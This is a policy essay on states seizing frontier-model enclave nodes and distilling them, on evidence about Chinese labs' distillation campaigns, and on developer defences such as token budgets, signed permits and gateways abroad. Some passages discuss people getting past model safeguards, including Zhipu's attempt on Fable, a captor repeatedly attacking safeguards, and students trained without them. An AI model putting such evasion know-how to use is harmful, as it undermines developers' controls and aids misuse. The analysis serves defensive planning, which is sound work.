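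Lambert says that a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts and that finding them is often the hardest part. The most useful prompts come with an environment where the student model can attempt the task and receive a score, such as a software project with automatic tests. Beren (2026) says in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the real bottlenecks are the variety of environments, their resistance to reward hacking, and errors in the scoring. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs.

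### Three kinds of captor

A state with no AI laboratory would have to build one while the seized nodes were failing. Lambert wrote in November 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025) that many Chinese companies needed only six months to come near the best open models, and that some had started from nothing. Those companies could recruit from their country's many AI researchers, so a state without such people would probably take longer. At the invented failure rate of 1% per day, only about 16 of the 100 nodes would still run after six months. The state could save the model's answers, but it could not use them to grade a student model's new attempts.

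A state with a capable laboratory already has GPUs, prompts and environments, and could use the seized model as a judge immediately. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models this way, because the fees would be too high and model judges are unreliable. A captor pays no fees, so only the unreliability would deter it. But a capable laboratory has less to gain, because it can produce much of the training data itself.

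The third captor passes the outputs to a laboratory abroad. At four characters per token, the 3.65 trillion tokens from the earlier example would fill about 15 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Foreign developers already buy logs of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But an archive contains only answers to the questions the captor thought to ask, so the laboratory would gain more if it could send its own prompts to the enclave over the internet. It would then have nearly the same access as a captor with its own laboratory, for as long as the connection and the nodes lasted. The captor would have to trust the laboratory to hand over the finished student model.

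### The case that distillation is central

How much these captors could gain depends partly on how much distillation has helped the companies accused of it. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued in June 2026 that distillation has helped them a great deal. Its report includes data cleaning along with a teacher's answers, traces and grades, so a teacher can contribute to every stage of training. The gains also build on each other, because a student that solves more problems after fine-tuning succeeds more often during reinforcement learning and so has more successes to learn from.

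The amounts also look large enough to matter. CNAS cites Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns is 23 to 62 times as much. Chinese developers have few other sources of such data, because China has no large industry of companies like Scale AI in the United States, which pays experts to write training examples.

CNAS also argues that the companies, which compete in a harsh market, would be unlikely to put serious effort into these campaigns if distillation did not help them. Researchers in China have said as much, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, whom CNAS quotes urging Chinese companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts".

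The imbalance in computing power strengthens the argument. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in the United States and 14% in China. If Chinese models stay close behind with so much less, distillation could make up the difference, because it leaves the work of generating data to American machines. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation has made development significantly faster and cheaper for the Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data the company took.

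Even a company that never queried an American model could benefit. CNAS notes that once one developer has built the gains into an open-weight model, others can distill from that model freely.

### The case that it is one input among several

Lambert sees distillation as a starting point, most useful when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer could collect some prompts, get answers from a frontier model and fine-tune on them. The developer would then begin a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert expects the teacher model to contribute less to the result as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training.

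In February he thought that the data MiniMax and Moonshot took could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. He still would not call distillation a crucial factor in what these companies' models can do.

Beren goes further and expects that losing access to American models would not seriously slow Chinese companies. A company without a teacher model can use rejection sampling on its own model's answers, which is less efficient but works. American companies pay human experts for similar data, and Chinese companies could do that too. He suspects they prefer to use models because models are far cheaper than experts. If so, the argument from behavior is much weaker, because a company might run a very large campaign for only a modest gain.

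Kevin Xu wrote Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* in June 2026, after visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories. He agrees with CNAS that China lacks a data industry but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that such an industry is easy to build and the end of distillation would therefore be a temporary setback. Xu also thought that laboratories inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba's, needed distillation less because they have data from the rest of the business. That view now looks doubtful, because Anthropic has since attributed the largest campaign it has recorded to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). If Beren is right about the price, even a company with plenty of data might distill.

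### How far open models trail closed ones

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

Other comparisons give longer lags. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot practice on, as on public ones. It also warns that companies hosting open models for such tests may run them badly, which would make the gap look too large. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, one on cyberattack and defense skills and one on understanding photos of furniture assembly.

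| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | about 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 (Just Security) | about 7 months |

These figures measure how far behind the open models are, but they don't explain what keeps them close. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag grew slightly while American companies were reporting larger and larger distillation campaigns. That is weak evidence against the idea that distillation is closing the gap, but the gap might have grown more without distillation.

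Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag further on abstract puzzles. CNAS concedes that this pattern is also inconclusive, because science and programming may be easier to distill, or Chinese companies may have concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

### Models released after the alleged campaigns

The release dates cast some doubt on the claim by NSA, CISA and FBI that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Shen, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. But Anthropic had published Fable 5's safety document on June 9, so Moonshot may have had about five weeks. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

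Fine-tuning takes only days, so five weeks would be enough to add some of Fable's answers near the end of K3's training, but not to build its general ability, which must have come from earlier work or earlier teachers. The three agencies also name several older Claude and GPT models as teachers.

Anthropic's account of Alibaba has a similar problem. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Epoch AI's data show that Alibaba had released the first Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models by the end of March 2026. The exchanges from May to July could have improved only later models, so the claim about the early ones can be true only if there was an earlier campaign.

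MiniMax's campaign is the best documented. Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. This is good evidence that MiniMax used the data, but it cannot show how good the model would have been without that data.

The companies were also improving in other ways. Lambert credits Chinese laboratories with excellent systems for reinforcement learning. Just Security reports that a senior US official believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled NVIDIA chips. If so, the shortage of computing power is smaller than it appears. Developers also learn from each other's open models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

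### What would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

An easier test may already be under way. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) that new safeguards had cut the data distillers obtain from Claude by 90 to 99%. If distillation is central, models whose training began after that date should fall further behind, especially in the skills their developers had been taking from Claude. If Lambert and Beren are right, the lag should barely change.

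The distillers may have spoiled this test by switching to a different teacher model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes a report that both companies then relied heavily on OpenAI's model for their newest releases. The claim comes from anonymous sources, and Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. A fair test would need all the main American developers to cut off access at about the same time. It would also have to use private benchmarks and account for data the companies had already stored.

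Distillation probably helps, most of all where a developer has little data of its own, but nobody outside the companies can yet say by how much. A captor would have better access to the model than any of these companies, including unlimited grading. It would still face the bottlenecks that Lambert and Beren describe, because more text from the teacher does not supply good environments or the computing power for reinforcement learning. Companies with strong laboratories and, allegedly, large amounts of distilled data still trail the frontier by several months. A captor with a capable laboratory might match the seized model in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, but there is no example of anyone building a full equal this way.

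### A seized model falls behind

Developers elsewhere keep releasing better models after a seizure. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, so the frontier rose by about one point per month. A captor that had seized GPT-5 on its release day would have held one of the best models in the world, but by April 20, 2026, eight and a half months later, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The margins of error on these scores overlap, so the date when a downloadable model caught up with GPT-5 is approximate.

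Suppose that a captor seizes a model with a score of 158 when the best open model scores 150, and that open and closed models both continue to gain a point per month:

| Months after the seizure | Seized model | Best closed model | Best open model | Seized model's lead over open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 158 | 150 | 8 |
| 3 | 158 | 161 | 153 | 5 |
| 6 | 158 | 164 | 156 | 2 |
| 9 | 158 | 167 | 159 | −1 |

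A student that took six months to train and copied its teacher perfectly would be only two points better than a model available for free. A laboratory with everything ready could finish sooner. The 100 nodes would need about three days to produce 400 billion tokens at DeepSeek's speed, and fine-tuning would take a few more days. Reinforcement learning and testing would take most of the remaining time. It seems plausible that the whole project would take a few months, but this is a guess, since nobody has published a timetable for one like it.

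The lead could last longer than the table suggests if private benchmarks measure the gap more accurately, or if the captor mainly wants cyber skills, where open models trail by more. It would also last longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

The model's age matters more for some kinds of work than others. A model that could write good accounting software on the day of the seizure can still do so a year later. But in cyberattacks, the captor competes with defenders, who may use newer models to find and fix flaws before the captor can exploit them.

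### Putting the model to work or copying it

A captor can use the seized model immediately, without training anything. The companies accused of distillation reportedly also used models directly. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. Infobae reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure and advance its research on model designs and reinforcement learning environments. A captor with a laboratory could likewise use the seized model to help build its successor.

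The captor would probably run out of useful work before it ran out of capacity. If a programming task took one million output tokens (an invented figure), 100 nodes would complete about 49,000 tasks per day at the slower rate that Asad and Grunseid measured. Few organizations could describe that many tasks well enough for a model to carry them out. The captor could also use the records of finished work as training examples, so some of the capacity spent on its own tasks would also help it copy the model. But those tasks would cover a narrower range of skills than prompts chosen for training.

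Safeguards limit a captor's direct use of the model most when the captor wants to do harm. Infobae reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, first tried to extract Fable's cyber skills but found its defenses too hard to get past, so it switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6. A captor has no second model to switch to, but it can keep attacking the safeguards for as long as the nodes last.

A copy need not have those safeguards. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says that Zhipu extracted cyber skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. A US government center judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far, able to build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. If the seized model refused such work, the captor could still teach a student model programming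 and then train that model further on cyberattacks with automatic tests.

| | Seized model | Student | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the captor can use it | Immediately | After some months | Immediately |
| Ability at the time of the seizure | Frontier | None yet | About 8 ECI points lower |
| Where it runs | On the surviving nodes | On any suitable machines | On any suitable machines |
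| How long it lasts | Until the last node fails | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| Safeguards | Those in place at the seizure | Only those the captor adds | Removable by further training |

An open model has the same advantages over the seized one as the student does, so training the student is worth the effort only if it is clearly better than the open models available when it is finished. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

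A captor also can't put off the decision for long. If 1% of the remaining nodes failed each day, half of all the output the captor could ever get would come in the first 69 days. A state with no laboratory would probably spend most of that time hiring engineers and buying GPUs, so it would gain more by putting the model to work and saving the answers.

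## How can a developer cap the loss, and what does the cap cost the lawful customer?

Before any seizure, a developer can limit how many tokens an enclave may produce without new permission. A low limit leaves a captor with few tokens, but it also cuts off lawful customers soon after the facility loses contact with the developer.

### How large an allowance?

Suppose a facility has *N* nodes, and the developer wants each of them to keep serving customers for *T* days without contact. If a node can produce *r* tokens per day at full speed and customers normally use a share *u* of that, each node needs a budget of *u* × *r* × *T* tokens. Once the developer stops signing permits, the captor can get at most

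*L* = *N* × *u* × *r* × *T*

tokens from the whole facility. This is the worst case, in which every enclave has just received a full budget. An operator planning a takeover could choose such a moment.

At DeepSeek's rate of 1.28 billion tokens per node per day and an assumed utilization of 30%, customers use 384 million tokens per node per day. A three-day allowance for 100 nodes would therefore let an operator who seized them extract about 115 billion tokens. That is 3.6 times the 32 billion estimated for the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026. To limit the loss to 32 billion tokens, the developer could allow only 20 hours of normal service.

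| Normal service without contact | Most the captor can get from 100 nodes | Compared with 32 billion | Time to use it up at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 9.6 billion | 0.3 times | 1.8 hours |
| 20 hours | 32 billion | the same | 6 hours |
| 3 days | 115 billion | 3.6 times | 22 hours |
| 7 days | 269 billion | 8.4 times | 2 days |
| 30 days | 1,152 billion | 36 times | 9 days |

A permit that expired after three days, regardless of output, would be much worse for the developer than a token budget, because the captor could run the nodes at full speed for all three days and collect 384 billion tokens. A token budget is also better for lawful customers, because they can ration it. If they cut their use to a third during an outage, a three-day budget lasts nine days.

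The formula starts from the moment the developer stops signing permits. If the captor hides the takeover for a day and the developer renews budgets on request, the captor can run at full speed all day and still have full budgets at the end, for a total of about 243 billion tokens. If the developer signs only enough permits for normal use, the total is about 154 billion, but honest customers have to wait for extra tokens whenever demand rises unexpectedly.

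A cap of 32 billion tokens is a convenient reference point but not a safe limit, because the training examples for the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 came to an estimated 4 billion tokens. A cap at that lower amount would allow only two and a half hours of normal service. A captor without good prompts would waste much of any token allowance, and hidden reasoning would use up part of it, but the developer can't count on either.

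### Small sites can have long allowances

At the same rate and utilization, a loss of 32 billion tokens corresponds to 83 node-days of normal service, which the developer can divide between nodes and days as it likes:

| Nodes | Normal service without contact for a loss of 32 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 hours |
| 10 | 8 days |
| 2 | 42 days |

A hospital or ministry with two nodes could therefore keep running while cut off for over a month, at no greater risk than a large commercial site that stops after 20 hours. However, the developer has to count every node that the same captor could seize, because a government could take over many small sites at once.

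A large facility can mix both kinds of allowance. If 2 of the 100 nodes had budgets for 30 days and the other 98 had budgets for 12 hours, the captor could get at most about 42 billion tokens. The two nodes could keep the most important services running while everyone else waited, but someone would have to choose those services in advance. The captor could also use the two nodes' budgets for its own prompts, unless a signing key outside its reach protected those nodes.

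### One budget for the whole facility

Separate budgets for each node work well when any node can serve any customer, because an honest operator can send requests to nodes that still have tokens. They work less well when customers have their own nodes. Suppose any one node might run at 60% of capacity for three days while the facility averages 30%. Nobody knows in advance which node that will be, so every node needs a budget for 60%, and the possible loss doubles to 230 billion tokens. A single budget for the facility could stay at 115 billion, and other nodes could still use the tokens left over when one crashed.

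A facility-wide budget needs a trusted part that keeps the total and that the captor cannot copy or reset. One possible design uses an additional enclave as the counter:

1. The counter enclave creates a fresh key and proves through attestation that it runs the approved code. The developer signs a permit for 115 billion tokens that names this key.
2. A serving enclave that runs low sends the counter a random number and asks for a block of, say, 10 million tokens.
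3. The counter subtracts the block from the total before it replies, so a lost message wastes tokens but never creates any.
4. The serving enclave accepts the block only if the reply contains its random number and a signature from the key in the permit.

The captor could start a second counter, but it would have no permit. Like an enclave's own count, the design still assumes that the host cannot restore the counter's running memory. The counter is also a single point of failure. At normal use, a block of 10 million tokens lasts a node about 38 minutes, so if the counter crashed during an outage, the whole facility would stop within that time. Larger blocks would give the operator longer to react but tie up more of the budget in individual nodes. Splitting the budget equally between two counters would keep part of the service running if one crashed.

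If load is even and requests can go to any node, a facility-wide budget reduces the loss very little, and separate budgets are simpler. A facility-wide budget seems worth the added complexity mainly at sites with many dedicated nodes.

### The other choices

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping requester keys outside the country | New prompts, once the developer closes its gateway | Prompts signed with any key that a local customer holds | Slower answers, and no service while the connection is down |
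| Returning no logits or reasoning traces | Recovery of the last layer and training on exact traces | Answers, explanations and grades | Customers have less control over the output and find it harder to check |
| Placing only smaller or older models abroad | Access to the developer's best model | Unlimited use of a weaker one, unless another measure stops it | Local customers get a worse model |
| Stopping on loss of contact | Output after the time limit | Output at full speed until then | Any outage longer than the limit stops the service |

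A gateway abroad lets a captor extract the least, but it is the most fragile option for customers because it has no allowance. It also sends their requests through the developer's country. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026), technology policy researcher Chavez distinguishes two American powers that worry foreign governments. The "kill switch" is the power to cut off a service through sanctions or export controls, and the "long arm" is the power to compel an American company to hand over data it holds abroad. The developer could avoid reading the requests by signing only a hash of each, as MLCapsule does, though it would still learn when and how often a customer used the model.

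Deploying an older model limits what the captor can gain over the open models it could download for free. At the recent pace of open models, a six-month-old closed model would lead the best open model by only about two points on Epoch AI's index. The captor would have little reason to distill it, but customers would also have little reason to pay for it. Private benchmarks show a larger gap, so the model might keep more of its value for both the captor and customers.

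Deploying a smaller model might only slightly reduce what a captor gains from distillation, because the best teacher is often smaller than the strongest model available. Customers, meanwhile, lose ability on every hard question.

Policy researchers have discussed choosing models by country but have not settled which model should go where. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, recommended "limited exposure to frontier capabilities" in countries whose legal systems cannot support credible oversight, along with contractual control and monitoring while the systems run. Brookings leaves the question of which workloads belong in which countries to future research.

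A developer can also combine these measures. Every site can return only text. A gateway abroad suits ordinary commercial customers who can tolerate an occasional outage, while token budgets suit the few who cannot. A developer unwilling to risk its best model can serve it from home and place an older one abroad.

### A hospital behind a cut cable

Suppose doctors at a hospital use the model to summarize patient records, and a ship's anchor cuts the cable that connects their country to the developer. The developer's permits stop arriving, even though nobody has seized anything. If requests pass through a gateway abroad, the summaries stop at once. With a three-day token budget, they stop on the fourth day unless the hospital rations its use.

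A signed permit takes up only a few hundred bytes, so a satellite link too slow for patient records could carry it. A hospital with such a link could manage with a short allowance, while one without it would need a longer allowance, which would expose the developer to a larger loss. In a war, the satellite link and the hospital's main connection might fail together, when the hospital most needed the model.

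Even an intact connection would not help if someone ordered the developer to stop signing permits. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the US order against Mythos and Fable at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and announced the shutdown the same day. Access returned about two and a half weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls (Fortune, July 1, 2026). To keep 100 nodes running normally for 18 days without permits, a developer would have to accept that a captor could get about 690 billion tokens.

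Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer that could switch to one of them kept some service. The hospital could prepare for a loss of service by keeping a second model on its own machines. An open-weight model is especially suitable because a captor gains nothing by seizing what anyone can download. The doctors would get weaker summaries for a few days instead of none. But they would have to test the second model in advance, and the hospital would have to pay for machines it rarely used.

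TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*, an opinion article by the founder of Prem AI, proposes testing whether a hospital can keep running its system if its relationship with the supplier changes. The test is reasonable, though the founder has a commercial interest in it because his company sells AI that customers control themselves. A hospital that depends on permits fails the test once its last tokens run out.

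### A government that does not want to ask permission

A host government has a broader objection. If the model needs a permit from a foreign company to run, that company can shut it down, and the company's own government can order the shutdown. The permit protects the developer from a captor, but it also creates the remote shutdown that many governments are trying to avoid.

The June order had precedents. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, which handles 8% of India's refining capacity, to comply with European Union sanctions. No Indian court or law had required the suspension, as Guttula (2026) points out in the newspaper column *Someone Else Owns India's Off Switch*. After the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. According to Chavez, Microsoft first told the British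 parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, then corrected this as inaccurate.

Officials have since described the problem in similar terms:

- In March 2026, Danylo Tsvok, the chief AI officer of Ukraine's digital ministry, said that state services should not depend on foreign policy or the decisions of private companies. Ukraine uses foreign models but wants them on servers that the state controls, according to 24 Канал's *Як Україна готується до відключення ШІ в оборонці*.
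- In June, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said that one aim of its new technology package was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.
- Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, that the June cutoff showed technological sovereignty "was never abstract".
- In October, George Williamson, who heads Britain's Alan Turing Institute, said that the country needs AI of its own so that it does not rely on foreign systems that others could cut off. Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, reported his remarks.

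Businesses have been slower to prepare. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that many executives had been "very reluctant" to acknowledge the danger.

Some experts think Europeans have read too much into the June order. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, says it may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a cybersecurity risk, but was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe. Chavez notes that it applied to every foreign national and did not single out a country. This matters for judging American motives, but less for a ministry planning for outages, because its service stops either way.

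#### What the companies reply

Anthropic apologized to its customers and objected to the order, but complied. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, which this order did not follow. By complying, Anthropic conceded the host government's main point, because even a developer that opposes a shutdown has to carry it out.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon have committed to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Microsoft also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to suspend service. Chavez concludes that such measures can slow a cutoff and make it harder to hide, but that a sanctions order overrides any contract.

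Meinhardt and colleagues describe OpenAI, by contrast, as selling access rather than ownership, on the grounds that most countries could not realistically have an independent frontier model. A government that accepts this argument would still want to know how long its access would last in a dispute.

Some customers want no outside connection. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell disconnected clouds for defense and critical infrastructure, partly as protection against kill switches, though Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated these clouds are. A token budget works poorly at a disconnected site. If the developer delivered permits every 90 days, two nodes would need an allowance of only 69 billion tokens, but 100 nodes would need about 3.5 trillion, nearly as much as they could produce in a month at full speed with no limit.

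#### Could the two sides agree on a number?

The developer and the host government could negotiate *T* openly, so the government would know how many days of service it had after any dispute and the developer would know the most it could lose. Any promised notice period before a shutdown also counts toward *T*, because the developer keeps signing during it. With two weeks' notice, 100 nodes would use another 538 billion tokens at the normal rate.

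Chavez proposes that Washington limit its own power in a similar way. The government would cut off trusted partners only for specified reasons, such as the theft of weights or a serious security breach, and would normally give them notice and a chance to fix the problem. An emergency procedure could allow a faster cutoff. AI that supports essential public services, such as health care, would keep running even during a full cutoff.

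The exception for health care becomes a problem if the captor holds the building that serves the hospital. Every permit for the hospital then also gives the captor tokens, unless the hospital's requests carry signatures that the captor can't forge. The captor could also cite the patients when it demands more permits. The developer could refuse more easily if the hospital had its own small site, or an open model as a fallback.

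No existing American promise covers permits either. The US assurance of continued chip supplies to the UAE, which US officials have called "ironclad", is neither a law nor a general pledge against cutoffs. It also depends on the UAE keeping to security terms, which a seizure would presumably break.

### Which measures are in use?

Companies already sell the basic arrangement, in which an enclave receives a model's keys only after attestation. In October 2025, the security company Fortanix (2025) announced such a platform with NVIDIA for customers' own premises. Its marketing page quotes an engineer at the speech-model company ElevenLabs, who says the arrangement lets organizations run ElevenLabs models on their own servers, though Fortanix does not name any of those organizations. The language-model developer Cohere also sells an enclave product, Model Vault Encrypted, which combines confidential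 virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

None of this shows that anyone limits output in case of a seizure. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains attestation and encrypted requests but doesn't describe a token budget or a stop when contact is lost. NVIDIA lets the customer decide who may call the model and where the answers go, which is the opposite of keeping requester keys with the developer. NVIDIA's introduction to the same design lists less dependence on the metered fees of ordinary APIs as a reason for customers to host models themselves. A token budget would meter their use again, although the developer could charge a flat price for the permits.

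| Measure | Evidence of use |
|---|---|
| Key release after attestation | Commercial products |
| Withheld logits and hidden reasoning | Common on ordinary APIs |
| Requester keys held abroad | Developers control access to their own APIs, but no documented case at a foreign enclave |
| Smaller or older models abroad | Ukraine uses Google's small open model Gemma in a government service, but no developer is known to restrict models because of seizure risk |
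| Token or query budget in an enclave | MLCapsule's research prototype |
| Stop on loss of contact | Proposals for AI chips |

Even hiding a proprietary model's weights on someone else's machines is still a research project for some companies. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the company and its partner Tinfoil as "investigating" how to combine existing technologies to do this. According to Chavez, Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault" to isolate chips and weights at the Emirati company G42. That would protect the weights but would not limit what the model answers.

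A developer might use a token budget without publishing it, so the lack of published documents is only weak evidence that no such budget exists. But it would be hard to keep the budget secret from customers for long, because they would need to know how many days of service they had left before they could safely build a hospital's work around the model.
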